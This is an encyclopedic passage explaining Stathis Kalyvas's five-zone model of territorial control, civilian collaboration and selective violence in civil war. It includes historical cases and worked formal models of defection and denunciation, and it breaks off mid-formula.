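# The five-zone model of territorial control and selective violence in irregular war

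## What does the theory explain, and what do its terms mean?

The five-zone model is a political science theory about where armed groups kill civilians in civil war, whom they pick, and which side does the killing. Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist then at Yale University, set it out in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), which draws on histories of many wars and his own fieldwork in Greece. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), he calls the whole theory the "control-collaboration model," of which the five zones are the spatial part.

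Kalyvas opens the book's *Introduction* with two villages on the edge of the Argolid plain in southern Greece. Manesi and Gerbesi were both conservative villages of small family farms, and their people were mainly of Albanian descent. The villagers intermarried and shared surnames. During the German occupation, men from both villages joined resistance organisations, and both villages suffered German reprisals. In August 1944, guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, including old people and small children. Neighbours and even relatives of the victims helped plan the massacre. The same guerrillas came to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers thwarted them.

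Poverty, religion, ethnicity and politics cannot explain the difference, because the villages had all of these in common. Two familiar views of civil war cannot explain it either. In an article, Kalyvas described them as a "war of all against all", in which private motives break loose, and a war of abstract group loyalties and beliefs. General lawlessness should not have stopped at the edge of Manesi, and hatred between political camps should have done about the same harm to both villages. One pair of villages proves very little, but it does show that an explanation has to account for differences between individual villages.

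Kalyvas argues that civilians in an irregular war tend to help whichever side controls the place where they live, and that armed groups kill selectively mostly where their control is dominant but incomplete. Selective killing singles out individuals for what they are believed to have done.

The idea of comparing places within a single conflict was old, but students of civil war had mostly neglected it. Kalyvas traces it to Donald Greer's 1935 study of the French revolutionary Terror, which mapped executions across the provinces of France. Greer found that most took place in Paris, near the frontier and in regions in revolt, and concluded that the authorities used terror as a weapon against opponents and not just to express doctrine. He did not adjust for population. For decades afterwards, most scholars who counted conflict did so by country because their data were national. Scholars of riots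 made local comparisons sooner. Ashutosh Varshney and Steven Wilkinson compared Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims often rioted with cities where they seldom did. Kalyvas's book was one of the first to combine theory and local data on the killing of civilians in civil war, and it appeared while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were reviving interest in insurgency.

### Irregular war and the identification problem

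Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, defines civil war as armed combat within a recognised sovereign entity between parties who were subject to a common authority when the fighting began. This definition covers most revolutions, anticolonial uprisings and resistance to foreign occupiers, so it includes the killings at Gerbesi even though the Germans still occupied Greece.

The theory concerns irregular wars, which have no front lines and in which at least one side's fighters and agents hide among civilians. The boundaries between the two sides are blurred, and they move. A map of such a war shows a patchwork instead of the two blocks of territory seen in a conventional war, and the patchwork gets messier as the map gets more detailed. The chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I* (Kalyvas, 2006) gives the example of northern Morazán in El Salvador, where army officers saw the towns and hamlets in varying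 shades of pink and red.

The two sides are the incumbent, which is the government or occupying power, and the insurgent, which challenges it. Because fighters and agents live among the population, an armed actor cannot tell its enemies and their helpers from everybody else. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

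This problem hurts the incumbent most, because the insurgents, as the weaker side, do most of the hiding. But insurgents also have an identification problem, because the villagers who shelter them can turn them in and spies can join them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. By 1983, the Communist government in Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents inside insurgent units and another 714 in underground political organisations. Fear of such agents can also do great damage. In the Philippines, Communist rebels hunting for informers killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988.

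Fighters stay hidden because they refuse to identify themselves and the people around them do not point them out. Sometimes the neighbours do not know who the agents are, but Kalyvas holds that far more often they know and keep quiet out of sympathy, fear or both. Even an army with far better weapons therefore needs local people to tell it who the fighters are.

### Support as an attitude and support as behaviour

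Soldiers and scholars hold that irregular wars depend on popular support, but they use the phrase for two different things. It can mean people's attitudes (what they prefer or believe, and whom they want to win) or their behaviour (whom they feed, pay, warn or inform). In peacetime, attitudes are a tolerable guide to behaviour, but in war the two diverge.

Kalyvas takes his best illustration from Stuart Herrington's account of Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam. A rice farmer there might stand under a banner at an antigovernment rally at midnight, acting the part of an outraged peasant while a Communist cadre watched. The next morning he could send his children to the new government school and walk to the village office to vote while the government's hamlet chief looked on. The Vietcong, the Communist insurgents, would then report that 90 per cent of the villagers actively backed the revolution,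 and the village chief would report that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communists. Both reports could be accurate about what people did but would be weak evidence of what the farmer wanted.

Throughout the literature on insurgency, writers who favour the rebels treat help given to the rebels as sincere and help given to the government as coerced, while writers who favour the government do the reverse. The behaviour is consistent with both interpretations, and private documents help only a little in deciding between them. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities opened letters from the Montpellier region. Of the 4,352 that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. These figures contradict what many observers assumed about French opinion, but anyone who suspected a censor had good reason to express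 hostility to the resistance.

Kalyvas therefore bases the theory on behaviour rather than attitudes. He assumes that a small minority is strongly committed and that most people have weak or shifting preferences, which they weigh against the wish to survive, though he does not claim that beliefs are absent or unimportant. The figures he collects broadly fit this assumption. Across seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962, one count put the strong supporters of both sides together at an average of 7 per cent. In Lebanon, less than a fifth of the population actively supported any faction during fifteen years of war. Elisabeth Wood estimated a higher share in the parts of El Salvador she studied, where about a third of the peasants who had not fled supported the insurgents. Even there, most people fell outside the committed group, and the theory has to explain their conduct.

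A conversation in Mozambique illustrates the position of that majority. The journalist William Finnegan asked a man whether people would recognise "bandits" who came into town and hand them to the police. The man said not necessarily, because the police were not popular. He also answered "not necessarily" when asked whether the bandits were popular.

### Control and the five zones

Control is the extent to which one armed actor rules a place and keeps its rival out. In Kalyvas's definition, the incumbent controls an area if its troops and officials can move there safely by day and by night. Insurgents control an area if they can prevent government forces from operating there at any hour, and if the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men there. One of his sources calls the area between these the twilight zone. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, garrisons held nominal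 control while partisans raided and took reprisals at night. In other parts, neither side had enough men to command steady obedience, and the Germans appeared only now and then to seize food or round up labour.

The model cuts this range into five.

| Zone | Who controls it | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incumbent, fully | Undivided |
| 2 | Incumbent dominant, insurgents still have access | Fragmented |
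| 3 | Parity: both sides equally strong | Fragmented |
| 4 | Insurgents dominant, incumbent still has access | Fragmented |
| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Undivided |

Sovereignty is *segmented* when two actors each rule their own part of a country completely, as in zones 1 and 5. It is *fragmented* when both exercise limited rule over the same place, as in zones 2, 3 and 4. A war usually contains both arrangements. People in zones 1 and 5 obey different rulers but are in much the same position, because they have only one authority to satisfy, while people in the middle zones have two.

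At parity, in zone 3, both sides can reach a village and neither can keep the other out. This is not a vacuum, because Kalyvas assumes that when one actor leaves, the other moves in. A zone describes a particular village at a particular time, and a new garrison or a withdrawal can move the village to another zone even if nobody living there changes their mind.

### Collaboration, defection and denunciation

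Collaboration is behaviour that helps an armed actor, whatever the helper believes. The term does not imply treason here; a farmer who pays tax to the legal government is collaborating with it. Armed actors would like exclusive and complete collaboration from everyone. In practice, according to Kalyvas, they seek active help from a few dedicated people and passive but exclusive help from the rest, and they insist at a minimum that nobody betray them to the enemy.

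Defection means *active* collaboration with the rival, so the same act is defection from one side's standpoint and collaboration from the other's. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which Kalyvas lists three forms of defection: noncompliance (dodging taxes, complaining, running away), informing, and openly switching sides. Armed groups often treat people who complain or dodge taxes as enemy helpers, but in the theory they haven't defected unless they do something for the other side.

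To denounce is to give an armed actor information that marks a particular person for punishment. Every denunciation is an act of collaboration, but a villager can also collaborate without naming a neighbour, by feeding guerrillas, paying their levy or telling them which road the army took. Denouncing is riskier for the villager because the named person's relatives may retaliate through counterdenunciation, reporting the original denouncer to the rival actor. An armed group with enough control over a place can catch defectors without denunciations, through its own surveillance or administration. This is called direct monitoring.

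### Selective and indiscriminate violence

In Kalyvas's theory, violence mainly means the intentional killing of civilians. It excludes deaths from famine and unintended deaths. He counts anyone who is not a full-time member of an armed group as a civilian, including part-time helpers. He concentrates on homicide because researchers can measure it more reliably than beatings, threats or expulsions. As a result, an armed group that rules by kidnapping or extortion will look more peaceful in the data than it was.

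Selective violence targets individuals for what they are believed to have done, while indiscriminate violence targets people for belonging to a group, "irrespective of their individual actions" (Kalyvas 2004, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*). The group may be ethnic or religious, or simply the residents of a village. The distinction does not depend on how many people are killed or whether someone pointed at each victim. During the Spanish Civil War, a civil guard whose son had died at the front went to the jail in Toro and chose prisoners for execution, saying "This one, this one, this one!" without knowing who they were. Firing squads shot thirty-six people, and by this definition the killing was indiscriminate.

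Violence is selective when an armed group chooses its victims for acts it attributes to them, even if the attribution is wrong. The Irish Republican Army's executions of supposed informers between 1916 and 1923 count as selective, although Peter Hart compared them with British intelligence records and found that very few of the victims had informed.

The distinction matters because the theory treats violence mainly as a way to change how the rest of the population behaves. Selective violence gives people a reason to comply, because those who do not help the enemy can expect to be left alone. Indiscriminate violence removes that reason and gives people a motive to seek the rival's protection, if the rival can offer it.

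### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

Given a village's zone, the theory yields three predictions: whether killings of civilians are likely there, whether they will be selective or indiscriminate, and which side will commit them. It is easy to mistake the idea Kalyvas started from for the one he ended with. Guy Lancaster, reviewing *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports as a finding of the book that armed actors are likeliest to use violence where they are most vulnerable. Kalyvas used that thesis as his point of departure, but his predictions contradict it, since both sides are most vulnerable at parity and he expects no selective killing there. (Lancaster states the prediction about parity correctly further on.)

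Kalyvas calls the theory "agnostic about the intensity and timing of the violence". This limit matters because the book begins with the killings in Gerbesi. The model might predict that a selective killing was more likely in one village than in another, but it could not explain why five families died in Gerbesi rather than one, or why they died in August. It also takes military decisions as given, so it does not explain why an army garrisons one valley and abandons the next. The model does not depend on whether people defect or denounce others out of ideology, revenge or spite.

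The theory also does not explain why civil wars start. Kalyvas insists that a theory of their causes cannot double as a theory of the violence within them, and that his own is compatible with wars that begin in mass grievance and wars that begin in opportunity. He also limits it to coercive violence that meets two conditions. At least one armed actor must intend to govern the people it targets, which excludes genocide and mass deportation, and those people must be able to turn to a rival, which excludes state terror by an unchallenged government. Real campaigns can mix these types of violence or shift from one to another, but Kalyvas distinguishes them in practice by asking whether the targets can surrender. In many civil wars an amnesty spares or even rewards people who change sides, whereas people who give themselves up in a genocide are only killed sooner.

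## Why do civilians collaborate with whoever controls their area?

The rest of Kalyvas's theory depends on the proposition that the more control an armed actor has over a place, the more the people there will collaborate with it and the less they will defect to its rival. The proposition is about rates of collaboration and defection, so a few holdouts in a garrisoned town do not refute it.

During the American Revolution, loyalism flourished wherever the British could arrive in force, such as along the coast, in the lower Delaware valley and in Georgia. In most of New England, where the British hardly appeared, loyalists fled or kept quiet, and some served in the rebel armies. Collaboration also changes when control does. The Shining Path, Peru's Maoist insurgents, took the Ené Valley in 1988 and posted forces at its entry and exit points, and the population "joined" them. When the army began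 to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias to fight the Shining Path. In Greece in February 1949, a British military attaché reported that villagers were surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops arrived, but began to cooperate, especially with intelligence, once they realised that the soldiers meant to stay.

Kalyvas calls this record anecdotal, and he gathered most of it from histories written by others. His cases come from many countries and several centuries, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one war. However, a collection of examples cannot show how often the pattern fails.

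### Survival first

The proposition assumes that most people put survival first and only a small minority is strongly committed. The political scientist Mark Lichbach put active and militant supporters at about 5 per cent of a population and called this the "five percent rule". Kenneth Matthews, a BBC correspondent whom Communist rebels kidnapped in Greece in 1948, made a lower guess. After his release, he told British officials that no more than 1 per cent of the people in rebel territory supported the rebels, who nevertheless administered it effectively. He thought most of the others would settle down under rebel rule without liking it if they believed it would last.

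Using judicial records from wartime France, the historian Paul Jankowski estimated that only about 5 per cent of the men who joined the Milice, a militia that collaborated with the Germans, did so out of conviction. Between a quarter and a third joined to escape forced labour in Germany, some of them on the day their summons came. Young men avoiding this labour draft were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. The 5 per cent figure may well be too low, because men explaining themselves to a court had good reason to play down their convictions. But the contrast between city and countryside does not depend on what they told the judges.

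Kalyvas expects survival to matter more in civilians' decisions to collaborate as a war goes on, because armed groups run short of other things to offer. In the Mekong Delta, wealthier peasants fled their villages and the Vietcong redistributed their land, but the insecurity that had driven out the owners also made the land dangerous and unprofitable to farm. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, but later they often relied on a compulsory draft.

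In Valdemora, a small village near the front lines of the Spanish Civil War, people put survival first. When troops from either side demanded food, the mayor collected an equal amount from every family and sent it into the hills. Several people in the area died in 1936 for refusing such demands, and the villagers thought those people had wasted their lives.

Grievances still matter in this account, but people need protection before they can act on them. In Mozambique, thousands of peasants joined the RENAMO insurgents so they could destroy the hated new villages the government had created, but only after RENAMO had established military control and shut out the army. Peasants in Tanzania disliked their own new villages just as strongly, but no insurgent group challenged the state there, and their anger did not lead to an insurgency.

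### Seven paths from control to collaboration

Kalyvas lists seven ways control produces collaboration. The simplest is coercion. An actor in control can find its opponents, who then flee, die or change sides, and everyone else notices. In Colombia in the 1940s, Liberal bands killed or drove out the most active Conservatives in the villages they controlled, and the remaining villagers "converted" to Liberalism. Conservative bands did the same to Liberal villages. Kalyvas thinks violence matters less for this direct effect than for helping to make the other six possible.

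A force that can punish villagers can also protect them from its rival. In the Mekong village of Ban Long, collaboration with the Vietcong depended on who held Vinh Kim, a larger village nearby. A former Vietcong recalled that when his side held Vinh Kim, it could call meetings and recruit labour in Ban Long freely. When the government held Vinh Kim, the Vietcong in Ban Long had to keep secrets, guard against traitors and prepare to defend themselves.

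Where one side has ruled for a long time, joining it may hardly feel like a choice. The anthropologist Joseba Zulaika called this "mechanical ascription". In rural places such as Itziar, in the Basque country, men of fighting age could in theory choose between two sides, but all except a few politically sophisticated ones simply obeyed the official army. Recruits then draw their families into supporting the same side. In Malaya, nobody was surprised when a mother risked years in jail to smuggle food to a son among the insurgents.

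People also prefer to back the winner, and most villagers know little about the war beyond what happens near them. In Long An province during the war against the French, peasants could see that the Vietminh insurgents slept in the villages while village council members slept in army outposts. The wider course of a war matters too. By 1944, when Germany was plainly losing, between 10 and 20 per cent of Soviet partisans had previously collaborated with the Germans.

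An armed group that controls an area can offer civilians benefits as well as threaten them. In South Vietnam, the rent that peasants paid to landlords fell as Vietcong control rose, and peasants who lived near main roads and military posts paid much more. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control, not where landlords exploited peasants most, so control seems to have come before the benefits.

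Control also allows direct monitoring, because officials must be able to live in a village to register its inhabitants. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union in 1942 recommended appointing reliable mayors and local policemen in places that troops had recently cleared of partisans. These officials registered and screened every new arrival, and the report credited them with preventing new partisan bands from forming.

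The last path to collaboration begins with a place's reputation. On the Philippine island of Leyte during the Second World War, guerrillas assumed that anyone who lived in Tacloban, a town with a Japanese garrison, must be pro-Japanese. Some said they would kill any Tacloban man they caught. The townspeople came to fear and dislike the guerrillas, which gave them a reason to side with the garrison, whatever they had thought of it before.

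These paths should work at different speeds. Coercion and protection can change behaviour within days, but their effect should end when the garrison leaves. Family ties and reputations take longer to form and should remain after it has gone. The quick reversal in the Ené Valley seems to result from coercion or protection, though the case cannot separate the two. The examples illustrate each path but do not show how much each contributes to collaboration overall.

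### When does defection pay?

Kalyvas expresses the survival motive as a calculation by a villager deciding whether to defect from the side that controls the area or shares control of it. The benefit of defecting, *i*, may be money, promotion or the satisfaction of serving a cause. The penalty if the betrayed side catches the villager, *u*, may be prison, torture or death. The probability of being caught, whether through that side's own monitoring or a neighbour's denunciation, is *p*.

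The villager has a 1 − *p* chance of enjoying the payoff and a *p* chance of paying the cost. Defection therefore does not pay when

*pu* > (1 − *p*)*i*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*u* + *i*) > *i*, or

*p* > *i*/(*u* + *i*).

The fraction on the right is the highest risk of capture that the villager will accept. Kalyvas assumes that *u* is greater than *i* for the vast majority of people, which puts the fraction below one half for them. Someone who values survival more than the payoff will therefore not defect at even odds of capture.

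Control affects the villager's decision through *p*, the probability of capture. This probability is highest where the side the villager would betray has full control, and zero where the rival does.

This example uses invented numbers. People are tempted to help the insurgents and risk being caught by the incumbent. The loss from being caught, *u*, is 100 for everyone, and the probability of being caught, *p*, falls from 0.9 in zone 1 to 0 in zone 5. The gain from defecting without being caught, *i*, is 20 for an ordinary person, 150 for a committed person and 1,000 for a martyr. Each cell gives the expected payoff from defecting, (1 − *p*)*i* − *pu*, and whether the person defects.

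| Zone | *p* | Ordinary person (*i* = 20, threshold 0.17) | Committed person (*i* = 150, threshold 0.60) | Martyr (*i* = 1,000, threshold 0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −88, no | −75, no | +10, yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | −40, no | +25, yes | +450, yes |
| 3 | 0.15 | +2, yes | +112.5, yes | +835, yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | +14, yes | +137.5, yes | +945, yes |
| 5 | 0 | +20, yes | +150, yes | +1,000, yes |

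In Kalyvas's account, only martyrs help the insurgents under full incumbent control, while under dominant incumbent control highly committed people help them too. Defection picks up at parity and "explodes" in zones 4 and 5. The order of the zones reverses for people tempted to help the incumbent, because the insurgents are the ones who would catch them. An ordinary person at parity may therefore find it worthwhile to help both sides, much as the rice farmer in Hiep Hoa did.

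Under the formula, more people will help the insurgents if *p* falls as the incumbent's control weakens and nothing else changes. The zone in which ordinary people start to help them depends on the numbers. The ordinary person in the table gains only 2 at parity, and would wait until zone 4 if *p* at parity were 0.20 instead of 0.15. The example also holds *i* constant. Kalyvas notes that an armed actor will offer more for help where its control is weak, although it is less able to deliver on its promises there. He also assumes that people expect control to stay as it is. The Greek villagers who waited to see whether the soldiers would stay show why this assumption matters. A garrison that people expect to leave next week may have little effect on *p*.

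A more serious simplification is that the villager who does nothing receives zero, which implies that staying out of the war is safe. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, challenge the same assumption in research on why people join rebellions. Much of that research starts from a collective action problem. If a rebellion succeeds, everyone benefits, but the rebels bear the danger, so each person does best to stay home and let others fight. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that this holds only if joining is riskier than staying home. When an army punishes whole areas, people who stay out can face as much danger as the rebels or more, and some will join to manage the risk. Even in the Phoenix Program in Vietnam, a sophisticated campaign of targeted violence, they found that the risk to people who stayed out approached the risk to participants. They do not claim that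 the risks are equal in every insurgency.

To add their point to the formula, suppose that staying out carries an expected loss *c* that defecting removes. The highest acceptable risk then rises from *i*/(*u* + *i*) to (*i* + *c*)/(*u* + *i*). If *c* is 50, the ordinary person's threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.58, and they now defect in zone 2, where before only committed people and martyrs did. An incumbent that endangers people who have done nothing can therefore drive them to defect even where it has the upper hand.

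Joining the insurgents can also be fairly safe where they already rule. William McNeill, a historian who wrote about wartime Greece, observed that a soldier in ELAS, the Communist-led resistance army, lived much better than an ordinary peasant. A shortage of weapons was the main limit on the number of guerrillas.

### Does support produce control?

Collaboration and control may coincide because armed groups gain control where people already support them. The historian Vladimir Brovkin argued this about the Russian Civil War, writing that an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months without universal resentment of the previous administration.

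Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other, and that a mix of prewar preferences and military strength explains who first controls an area. He tries to separate cause from effect by setting out a sequence. At time t0, insurgents win a fight, or local people favour them, or both. The insurgents have control at t1, and collaboration with them rises by t2. At t3 the army drives them out by force alone. By t4 people are collaborating with the army, even if they preferred the insurgents. If the army stays long enough, their preferences may also shift by t5.

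The step from t3 to t4 is the important one for the argument, because force has shifted control towards one side while opinion favours the other. The forced relocation of peasants in South Vietnam comes close to this. Many peasants resented being moved into refugee camps by the government so much that they became Vietcong sympathisers, and some Vietcong cadres moved into the camps with them. American officials criticised the policy for these reasons. Yet the camps, which stood in government territory, never became a security problem, and American reports found that most refugees tended to collaborate with the authorities. The Vietcong sometimes bombed the camps.

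Research on a region of northern Greece also suggests that control mattered more than prewar political preferences. A village's distance from the town that served as the incumbent army's main base predicted almost perfectly how many men from the village joined the Communist-led resistance, with more recruits from villages farther away. The Communist Party's vote in 1936 was a poor predictor, though prewar preferences seemed to account for the remaining differences between villages at the same distance.

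A small town in northern Spain illustrates the last step, from t4 to t5. It was deeply divided before the civil war, when it became part of the Nationalist zone. The Nationalists decimated its Republican leaders in the first days and drafted its young men whatever their families' politics. The number of people who did not fulfil their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear alone could explain that fall, but it less easily explains why the next generation grew up united and Nationalist.

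Territorial control seems to matter even in ethnic wars, where observers often suppose that nobody will fight against their own group. Kalyvas (2008), in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, argues that people do, and that the best predictors are the extent of territorial control and the level of earlier insurgent violence. The second predictor suggests that an armed group's past violence can influence people's choices alongside current control.

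The time sequence is only a hypothetical example, so it shows that control can come before collaboration but not how often it does. It also doesn't explain how the insurgents first gained control. If popular preferences helped them take a village at t0, the same preferences could explain why people collaborate at t2.

Kalyvas therefore uses evidence from geography, which political opinion cannot have caused. Incumbents tend to hold towns, plains and main roads, while insurgents tend to hold mountains and other rough country. Nicaragua is a rare case of one organisation in both roles. When the Sandinistas were insurgents in the 1970s, many mountain zones supported them and the government held the towns. After they came to power, they held the towns in the 1980s, and many of the same mountain zones supported the contra insurgents. A lasting preference for one party could not explain this reversal.

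A lasting dislike of any government could also produce this pattern. Kalyvas himself lists rural norms of solidarity and traditions of rebellion among the reasons why the countryside suits insurgents. A mountain village might help rebels both because of these norms and traditions and because soldiers seldom reach it, and the two explanations cannot be separated by looking at terrain alone. The Vietnamese camps are better evidence because the same people changed their behaviour when they moved, although moving also took them away from the fighters and networks they had known.

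Tax collection is one of the tests that Kalyvas uses for control, but paying taxes is also a form of collaboration, so a researcher who relied on that test would find some of the predicted relationship between control and collaboration by definition. A fair test has to measure control separately from collaboration, using evidence such as where troops and officials are stationed and how freely they can move. Kalyvas's formal model takes the starting distribution of control as given, so it does not explain where control comes from.

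## When do civilians denounce their neighbours?

An armed group that controls a village can usually get food, taxes and labour from it without learning which villagers are secretly helping the other side. To kill selectively, the group needs names, which the neighbours know. A British officer in Malaya described his army's position as a set of vicious circles. It could not fight without information, get information without popular support, win support until the people were free from terrorism, or free them until it had killed the terrorists. He thought only information could break the circles.

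Kalyvas considers the other ways of getting names and finds each of them weak in a contested countryside. Captured papers and photographs are hard to interpret. Prisoners under torture may say anything to make the pain stop, although he concedes that hard evidence is lacking and that nobody would use torture if it always failed. Paid informers are expensive, hard to recruit and easy to spot. That leaves the casual tip from a civilian. (In his later review, Kalyvas accepts that armed groups sometimes get their information elsewhere.)

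Selective violence therefore requires both an armed group willing to kill and a civilian willing to supply a name. A Spanish woman said of a killing in the town of Zamora during the civil war, "If there had not been denouncers, there would not have been assassins." She blamed the person who had denounced the victim, because the gunman shot people without knowing who they were.

Researchers seldom observe denunciation directly, because people are ashamed of it. In the West Bank, hospitals have turned away the corpses of men accused of informing for Israel, and one informer's mother refused to claim his body. In his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas found several people who would admit to taking part in violence but nobody who would openly admit to denouncing someone. A rebel committee member quoted in *Empirics II* (Kalyvas 2012) came closest, though he spoke for the committee rather than himself: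 "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers." Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it consists of people explaining why they kept quiet.

Some people denounce out of loyalty to a cause, and others want to avenge an insult, take a neighbour's property or get rid of a rival. In the Norwegian village of Telavaag, a woman discovered that she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods that British agents brought, and the Germans learned from her that the agents were using the village. The Germans burned it down and deported all the men. Her information was correct, but many malicious denunciations are false. Denouncers face the same danger afterwards whatever their motive.

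### Why fear matters more than motive

Kalyvas argues that the risk of retaliation explains more than motive does about where and when civilians denounce their neighbours. Motive alone cannot explain the difference, because most villages have enough feuds, envy and political quarrels to supply one, and it takes only one or two people to start a series of denunciations.

The best evidence comes from Vietnam, where informing became riskier but people still held grudges. David Elliott, who studied the war in the Mekong Delta, concluded that the government's rural intelligence first declined mainly because it could no longer protect its agents. He inferred that those who informed for money decided it was not worth their lives, and that those with a grudge against the revolution found revenge far more dangerous. The decline was observed, but he was guessing at the agents' reasoning.

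Civilians' accounts support the guess. A Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had not denounced the leftists who caused his uncle's death because partisans were still roaming around the village and "you did not know what could happen to you". A woman in Northern Ireland knew who had killed her husband and saw the killers every day, but said nothing because her father and brothers lived in the area and would have had to leave the country. In Hiep Hoa, the home of the rice farmer who attended both sides' events, most villagers knew which families belonged to the Communist organisation but not which neighbours would report them to the Vietcong for saying so.

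People also hold back for reasons other than fear. In the Guatemalan town of Chimbal, almost nobody died during the army's occupation, although people died in all the surrounding towns. Residents told the anthropologist John Watanabe that this was because they were good Christians who had not denounced one another. Kalyvas also found Greek villages that stayed peaceful even when denouncing someone would have been rational. He suggests that people who had avoided violence in an earlier crisis felt bound to return the favour.

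### Counterdenunciation and anonymity

In a civil war, a victim's relatives can take revenge by counterdenunciation, which means denouncing the original denouncer to the rival army and leaving the killing to its soldiers. In a traditional blood feud, the relatives take revenge themselves, and custom determines which offences call for it. Most societies have no such custom, and most people are unwilling to kill. Counterdenunciation also suits armed groups that want to keep control of killing. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, required approval from its district committees for assassinations and forbade independent revenge killings.

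To counterdenounce, a victim's relatives need access to the rival group, and that group must be able to reach the person they name. The relatives also have to consider how the original denouncer's side may retaliate. Both constraints depend on who controls the area. Where the incumbent is dominant, a family that has lost someone because of a denunciation to the incumbent will struggle to find insurgents who can act, and it will be in danger if anyone sees it try.

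Denouncers could avoid all this by remaining anonymous, and armed groups often try to help them. Hooded informers, who point out suspects in a crowd, appear in most civil wars. When Iraqi soldiers raided the town of Aleze, a woman whispered to them that her neighbour had grenades. The soldiers searched the neighbour's house and found nothing, then made a show of searching the woman's house so that the neighbour would not suspect her.

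In a small community these precautions often fail. When the Germans brought a hooded informer to one Greek village, so many people in the square recognised him that he had to take the hood off. In Guatemala, a victim's relatives identified the masked members of a death squad. Denunciations that grow out of private quarrels are especially easy to trace, because neighbours know who had fallen out with the victim. Political informers who have no known quarrel with their targets are harder to identify.

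Complete anonymity is also a problem for armed groups because it protects people who make false accusations. But if armed groups make denouncers give their names, few people will come forward. American commanders in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar planned to show local sheikhs a list of 1,400 suspected insurgent contacts and ask them to confirm or deny each name. They dropped the plan because few sheikhs would have answered in front of other Iraqis.

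### The local committee's veto

Many armed groups have a local committee review denunciations before gunmen act on them. In the Greek villages that Kalyvas studied, people took accusations to a committee member or to somebody who knew one. The committee discussed the accusations and could pass on all the names, some of them or none. It shielded denouncers by taking much of the responsibility for what followed, and its members knew the village well enough to judge accusations. One rebel committee member recalled ignoring a young man who kept reporting that a girl's brother spoke against the organisation. The young man had fallen in love with the girl, and her brother stood in the way.

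Committee members run the same risk as denouncers, because a victim's family can blame them too. Members therefore have a reason to block denunciations that an individual might be willing to make.

In June 1944 the Germans came to Ermioni, a town of 2,212 people in the Argolid that the insurgent organisation EAM had ruled since the previous year. They arrested several men accused of belonging to EAM. An assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether to hand over fifteen local people and voted by secret ballot to deport more than half. The result surprised everyone. A smaller committee then sought advice in nearby Kranidi, whose committee had just learned that the Germans had shot six men it had handed over in the same way. The Kranidi committee advised the men from Ermioni to free everyone, and they did. When the rebels returned, the former prisoners spoke up for the town at the townspeople's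 request and prevented reprisals.

The secret ballot may explain why people voted for a harsher outcome than their neighbours expected. Voters could not be blamed individually, so the argument about retaliation would lead us to expect a harsher vote. The reversal supports the argument less clearly. According to the account, the committee wanted to prevent killings to which the town had not agreed, and the account does not mention fear of the insurgents. But the people of Ermioni did benefit from their restraint once control changed hands.

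### The two-villager game

Kalyvas expresses the argument as a game between two villagers, A and B, who support different organisations. Each chooses whether to denounce the other, and each can inform only his own organisation. The game uses these quantities:

- *x* is the value to a villager of his rival's death.
- *y* is the cost of his own death, which is larger than *x*.
- *r* is the extent to which a villager's own organisation controls the village and excludes the other.
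- *p* is the probability that A's organisation kills B if A denounces him.
- *q* is the probability that B's family then retaliates against A by denouncing him to B's organisation.

The probability of retaliation, *q*, falls as A's organisation gains control, because it can then protect him. If *p*′ and *q*′ are the corresponding probabilities when B denounces A, A's expected payoffs are as follows.

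| | B denounces | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A denounces | *p*(*x* − *qy*) + *p*′(*q*′*x* − *y*) | *p*(*x* − *qy*) |
| A stays silent | *p*′(*q*′*x* − *y*) | 0 |

The term *p*(*x* − *qy*) is A's expected payoff from his own denunciation. With probability *p*, B dies and A gains *x*, but A then loses *y* with probability *q*. The term *p*′(*q*′*x* − *y*) is A's expected payoff from B's denunciation. With probability *p*′, A dies, and his family may avenge him. This revenge counts as a gain for A, even though he is dead. Some of the book's formulas mix up *p* and *p*′, but its equilibria match the corrected payoffs above.

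Subtracting the bottom row from the top row shows what A gains by denouncing. In both columns the answer is *p*(*x* − *qy*). A therefore denounces B when

*x* > *qy*, or equivalently *q* < *x*/*y*.

The probability *p* affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one, because a denunciation that the organisation ignores brings neither reward nor retaliation. Kalyvas says in his prose that people are unlikely to denounce to an organisation too weak to act, but the formula would give that result only if denouncing had some other drawback, such as shame.

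The same rule applies to B with *q*′, which gives four possible equilibria:

- **Only A denounces** if *q* is below *x*/*y* and *q*′ is above it. This happens where A's organisation is much the stronger.
- **Only B denounces** if *q*′ is below *x*/*y* and *q* is above it, where B's organisation is much the stronger.
- **Both stay silent** if *q* and *q*′ are both above *x*/*y*, because neither organisation can protect its supporters.
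- **Both denounce** if *q* and *q*′ are both below *x*/*y*. Kalyvas considers this highly unlikely, because two rival organisations would both have to be strong enough to protect their people in the same village.

Kalyvas ran a simulation with *x* = 33 and *y* = 100, so a villager denounces when the risk of retaliation is below 0.33. He gives no formula for how *q* depends on *r*, but the curve

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(12(*r* − 0.6)))

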